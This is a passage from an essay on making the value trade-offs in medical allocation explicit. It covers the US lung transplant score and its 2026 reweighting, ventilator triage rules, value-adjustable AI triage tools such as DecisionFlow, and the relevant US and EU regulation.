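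The old priorities were only a starting point. According to Valapour and colleagues, several rounds of such analysis suggested giving 15% of the score to biological disadvantages and 20% to patient access, but OPTN's lung committee wanted to know more about the other weights. Valapour's team simulated six versions of the score ten times each. Physician's Weekly reports that in these simulations deaths on the waiting list fell by 36% to 47%, and fell more when distance counted for less and urgency for more. The Organ Donation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021) describes an online tool that let people change the weights and see how the ranking of patients changed.

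The table gives the original weights and those now in force, from OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025).

| Part of the score | March 2023 | May 2026 | What earns points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | 25 | 23.61 | Being likely to die within a year without a transplant |
| Outcome after transplant | 25 | 23.61 | Long expected survival, up to five years |
| Biology | 15 | 14.17 | A blood type, antibodies or height that rule out many donors |
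| Patient access | 25 | 23.61 | Being under 18, or having donated an organ |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | 15 | Being close to the donor's hospital |

Some of these choices are plainly ethical. Under the 2023 weights, children received 20 points for their age, and people who had once donated an organ received 5. The donor bonus rewards a past sacrifice, so no forecast of survival could justify it.

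The weights don't tell the whole story, because each part also has a formula that turns facts into points. If d is the number of days a candidate can expect to live in the next year without a transplant, and s the number in the five years after one, the 2023 formulas were

urgency points = 25 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

outcome points = 25 × s / 1,826

The outcome formula is a straight line, so each extra day of life adds the same number of points. The urgency formula is a steep curve that strongly favours people who are close to death. A candidate expected to live half the year gets only 4.2 of the 25 points, whereas a straight line would give 12.5. The two parts of the score therefore count a day of life quite differently, even though they have equal weights.

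### How the lung weights changed

The score seems to have worked well overall. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a review from February 2026, reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, with no drop in short-term survival after surgery. But patients with blood type O still had worse access. They can receive lungs only from type O donors, while type O lungs can go to patients of any blood type.

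In a comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, Neeraj Sinha writes that the transplant rate for patients with type O blood fell more than simulations had predicted after the lung allocation score removed the priority for patients with the same blood type as the donor. The score's weights were already public, but that had not shown how far the rate would fall. Because the weights were explicit, however, OPTN could respond in September 2023 by raising the points for type O.

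The next change was more controversial. Staff had increasingly been offering organs outside the official order, and the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) documented that the rise in this practice for lungs coincided with the introduction of the new score. On 20 November 2025, OPTN's board used an emergency procedure to increase the weight for placement efficiency from 10% to 15%, hoping that shorter distances would make the order easier to follow. The vote followed what the minutes of OPTN's executive committee describe as an HRSA directive. The change took effect on 7 May 2026 and will lapse after 12 months unless the board adopts it permanently.

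Raising one weight by five points sounds modest. But the board also replaced the formula for distance, and the combined effect can be large. Suppose two adults are alike in blood type, antibodies and height. Patient C can expect to live 73 days of the next year without a transplant and 1,100 days of the next five years with one. Patient D can expect 292 days without and 1,400 with. C's hospital is 900 nautical miles from the donor and D's is 100. The published formulas give these points:

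| | C, 2023 | D, 2023 | C, 2026 | D, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 12.6 | 0.9 | 11.9 | 0.9 |
| Outcome | 15.1 | 19.2 | 14.2 | 18.1 |
| Distance | 7.4 | 8.8 | 5.3 | 13.2 |
| Total | 35.1 | 28.9 | 31.4 | 32.2 |

C would have been well ahead in 2023, but now D comes first. Although the weight for distance rose by only half, D's advantage from being closer grew from 1.4 points to 8, because the new formula takes away most of the points between 400 and 1,000 miles. The weights alone don't show this, but someone with the formulas and a calculator can find it in a few minutes, which would be impossible with a secret score.

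In a letter to HRSA and OPTN, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and other patient groups objected that the lung committee had unanimously opposed the change. They said modelling had shown that the change would increase deaths on the waiting list, particularly among hard-to-match patients. Two directors of a Florida transplant programme warned in public comments that older patients with scarred lungs would lose out, and pointed out that hospitals unwilling to travel could already decline distant offers. The Lung Transplant Foundation later reported that the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation also considered the evidence inadequate.

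The board's aim was reasonable, since a fair order does patients little good if staff don't follow it. But it is hard to tell whether the change was needed. According to the OPTN board's April 2026 minutes, out-of-order offers had already declined since 2025, but the minutes don't report this for lungs specifically. In June, a board member was still asking for public figures by organ, according to OPTN.

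### The plan for kidneys

Kidneys were supposed to get a similar score. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Update* describes a concept paper in 2021, a request for feedback in 2022, and later discussion of what should earn points. No kidney version seems to have started by December 2026. ConsultantLive's *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* reports that 22.6% of kidney transplants from deceased donors in 2024 bypassed the official order. Publishing a better formula wouldn't help the patients whom staff had skipped.

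Another way to choose weights is to survey the public. Freedman and colleagues did this for kidney exchanges, in which living donors who don't match their own relatives swap recipients. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, they asked people to choose between patients who differed in age, drinking habits and general health. They turned the answers into a weight for each type of patient and used the weights to break ties between sets of swaps.

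A bad weight can do only limited damage, because the program looks first for the largest number of transplants. But the survey answers favoured patients who drank less, and many doctors would object to penalising someone for past drinking. A survey can establish what its respondents prefer, but not that those preferences are fair or that the respondents had any authority over the patients.

### Rules short enough to read

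A score with a dozen formulas is public, but few nurses could apply it during a surge. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2021) instead uses patient records to derive ventilator rules as decision trees, short series of questions that end in an action. One such rule might be to withdraw the ventilator if a patient's SOFA score is above 11 and has risen since the last check.

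Their method treats each patient's condition as a state that changes over time. At each check, staff choose an action, such as continuing or withdrawing ventilation, and the patient moves to a new state with a probability estimated from the data. Each combination of state and action has a penalty, and a computer searches for trees that keep the expected total penalty low. The search aims for a good tree because finding the best one would take too long.

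The team used records from 807 COVID-19 patients who had been on ventilators at a New York medical centre. In simulated shortages, its rules produced up to 25% fewer excess deaths than either New York's official guideline or first come, first served. The rules also excluded fewer patients than the guideline did. These results come from one hospital's patients, and the team notes that deliberately rationing ventilators to test such rules would be unethical.

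Grand-Clément's team argues that triage rules "must be exposed for public debate", partly because ethicists disagree about using age. A short decision tree makes that debate possible. If one of its questions is whether the patient is over 65, a disability group or a pensioners' charity can see that without a statistician's help.

But people can't tell from a readable tree how its makers chose it. Tracking every patient who might compete for a ventilator would be too complicated, so the method considers one patient at a time and uses the costs to represent the shortage. If the makers put a higher cost on keeping a ventilator in use, the computer will find a tree that has staff withdraw it sooner. People can see from the tree when staff should withdraw the ventilator, but they would also need to know the costs to argue about why.

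### Values that users can adjust

In *Computer Knows Best?* (2019), the philosopher Rosalind McDougall objected to building any single set of values into medical software. McDougall's example was IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments. A patient might prefer a shorter life with fewer side effects, but ranking treatments by how long they extend life puts longevity first. McDougall called for "value-flexible" systems that would rank treatments by each patient's priorities.

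DARPA, the American defence research agency, applied a related idea to triage in its In the Moment programme, which began in 2022. The agency looked for ways to match software to the attributes of trusted human decision-makers in emergencies where experts disagree about the right answer.

*DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to steer a language model with a declared priority. The model first lists the possible actions and the facts relevant to each. It then weights each fact according to the priority, drops those with very small weights, adds up what is left for each action, and recommends the action with the highest total. A user can inspect the weights as well as the recommendation.

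The researchers tested the method on 200 triage scenarios involving six attributes, such as fairness and moral desert (how far people deserve help). They asked models to act as a decision-maker with a high or low level of an attribute. With no special method, GPT-4 gave the intended answer 85.5% of the time for high settings and 14.5% for low ones. Those figures add up to 100%, as they would if the model had given the same answers whatever the setting. With DecisionFlow, the figures were about 78% and 55%. GPT-4o did better, with 90.5% and 68%, but still failed to give the intended answer for nearly a third of the low settings. Newer models may follow such instructions more reliably.

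A setting's name can also be misleading. Chen's team explains that when fairness is the priority, a medic should consider only how badly people are hurt, not their age. White and Lo thought it fair to prefer younger patients because they have lived least. A hospital that turned up "fairness" would be taking one side in that dispute, perhaps without noticing. Each model also sets its own numerical weights, so two models could respond differently to the same setting.

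### Who sets the dial?

McDougall's proposal works best when the person who sets the values is also the one affected by the result. In a shortage, treating one patient can mean not treating another. In Heydari's ventilator case, Patient A would want the system to count lives saved, while Patient B would want it to count years of life saved, so letting each patient adjust the software would not resolve their conflict.

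Letting the doctor choose the setting isn't much better if the doctor already knows who is waiting. A doctor who wanted to save a particular patient could try settings until the system gave that patient priority. A hospital could prevent this by fixing the setting before a shortage and logging any later change.

In Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions*, Kohane argues that developers can and should tune models to local differences in values, which he is studying in cities and rural areas in several countries. Local values are a good guide when a community bears the results of its own choice. But hospitals in the same region share patients, and Germany's disability commissioners didn't want survival to depend on where someone lives.

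The people who pay for care also have an interest in how the values are set. In *Medical AI's cost-benefit dilemma*, Owens and Bettelheim (2026) report a warning from Bob Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, that software which always does the most for each individual could bankrupt the system, while making cost-effectiveness the default would revive talk of "death panels". He proposes that tools give clinicians several recommendations and explain the trade-offs of each.

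That is sensible advice for ordinary care. In a ventilator shortage, though, a menu of recommendations leaves the choice to the triage officer on duty, and officers may choose differently. The default would also influence their choices. In the Hastings Center essay *When Medical AI Works Well* (2026), the philosopher Inmaculada de Melo-Martín points out that doctors may have to justify rejecting a system's recommendation but not following it.

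### What the law requires

American and European law mostly regulates discrimination, documentation and safety. It doesn't require a hospital to publish how its software weighs lives against years.

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule applying this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools", which include paper flowcharts as well as software. Since May 2025, providers have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools. The rule doesn't ban those inputs. A hospital would have to look closely at a triage model that used age, but it is less clear that it would have to do so for one that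 used only SOFA scores, even if the scores were less accurate for Black patients.

From January 2025, a separate federal rule required companies that sell certified health record systems to tell users about the predictive tools they supply, including each tool's purpose, inputs, training data and any tests of validity and fairness. These disclosures help users find out what a model predicts, but they don't have to include how a system resolves conflicts between values. In December 2025, HHS proposed dropping the requirements, so hospitals would be unwise to rely on them.

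The European Union's AI Act lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk. Developers will have to manage risks, check their data and make human oversight possible. They will also have to document what the system is designed to optimise and explain their main design choices, which comes closer to a statement of values than either American rule does. But that documentation is for regulators, and patients have no general right to read it. For triage systems, these duties have been postponed until 2 December 2027 by an amendment described in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

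### Does being explicit make things worse?

Keeping the values secret doesn't prevent lawsuits, though a hospital's lawyers might still advise against writing them down. Alabama's written criteria drew a complaint, and any published weight could draw a similar one. But Owens and Bettelheim describe a case in which patients and families accuse UnitedHealth of using a predictive tool in place of doctors to decide when rehabilitation or nursing care should end. UnitedHealth denies using the tool for coverage decisions. When a rule is public, a court can decide whether it is lawful without first having to establish what it was. This helps the people subject to the rule, though it may not help the defendant.

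Publishing a formula also shows people how to exploit it. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* notes that an earlier American lung score left out time on the waiting list, which patients and doctors could easily influence. The current score gives priority points for needing ECMO. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation bridge to transplant* raises the possibility that these points have changed how often doctors use ECMO and for whom. This could happen without dishonesty, because starting ECMO slightly earlier could be defensible and also move the patient up the list.

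Secrecy would give only limited protection, since transplant doctors see many decisions and would soon learn what gets a patient an organ. Small centres might take longer to learn this, which would put their patients at a disadvantage. A better approach is to use inputs that are hard to manipulate and to watch for sudden changes in treatment. The same applies to SOFA's points for treatment.

Perhaps people can agree on a policy only while it stays vague. In *Tragic Choices* (1978), Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt argued that societies often disguise how they ration life-saving goods, because an open choice would conflict with their belief that life is beyond price. Massachusetts avoided an open choice by using the phrase "magnitude of benefit". *Values and Principles* makes a similar observation about academic medical centres. Their AI policies all list roughly the same values, such as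 safety, equity and transparency, which are easy to agree on because they rule out so little.

Vagueness has some advantages when people apply the policy. A doctor can interpret "benefit" differently for two patients and explain why, and colleagues who disagree in theory may still agree about the case in front of them. Software can't leave the word undefined. If the hospital doesn't decide how much an extra year of life counts, a developer or the training data will determine it. So the argument for vagueness mainly supports keeping some decisions away from software, and gives little reason to let software make them with hidden weights.

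Another objection is that publishing a rule doesn't make it legitimate, and the lung score is the best evidence for this. Everyone could read the new weights, but publication gave critics no power to stop them. The experts on the lung committee had opposed the weights, and the public could comment only after the vote. Earlier that year, according to the American Society of Transplantation (AST), eight board members who represented patients and donors had resigned.

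Norman Daniels and James Sabin's account of fair rationing, accountability for reasonableness, makes publishing the reasons for a decision only one of four conditions. The people affected must also be able to recognise those reasons as relevant, there must be a way to appeal and revise the decision, and someone must enforce these conditions. By that standard, the lung process did badly on consultation but better on revision, because the emergency change expires unless the board adopts it after public comment.

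For ventilators, this suggests that statisticians and clinicians should produce the forecasts and simulate the effects of different weights, and that a public body that answers to voters should choose the weights after hearing from the groups most likely to lose out. Individual hospitals and software companies shouldn't be able to change them. The public body needs the legal power to decide, which Germany's parliament turned out to lack. It also needs to start early, because OPTN's emergency change took more than five months to come into force, while the worst of New York's ventilator shortage in Walsh's study lasted 15 days.
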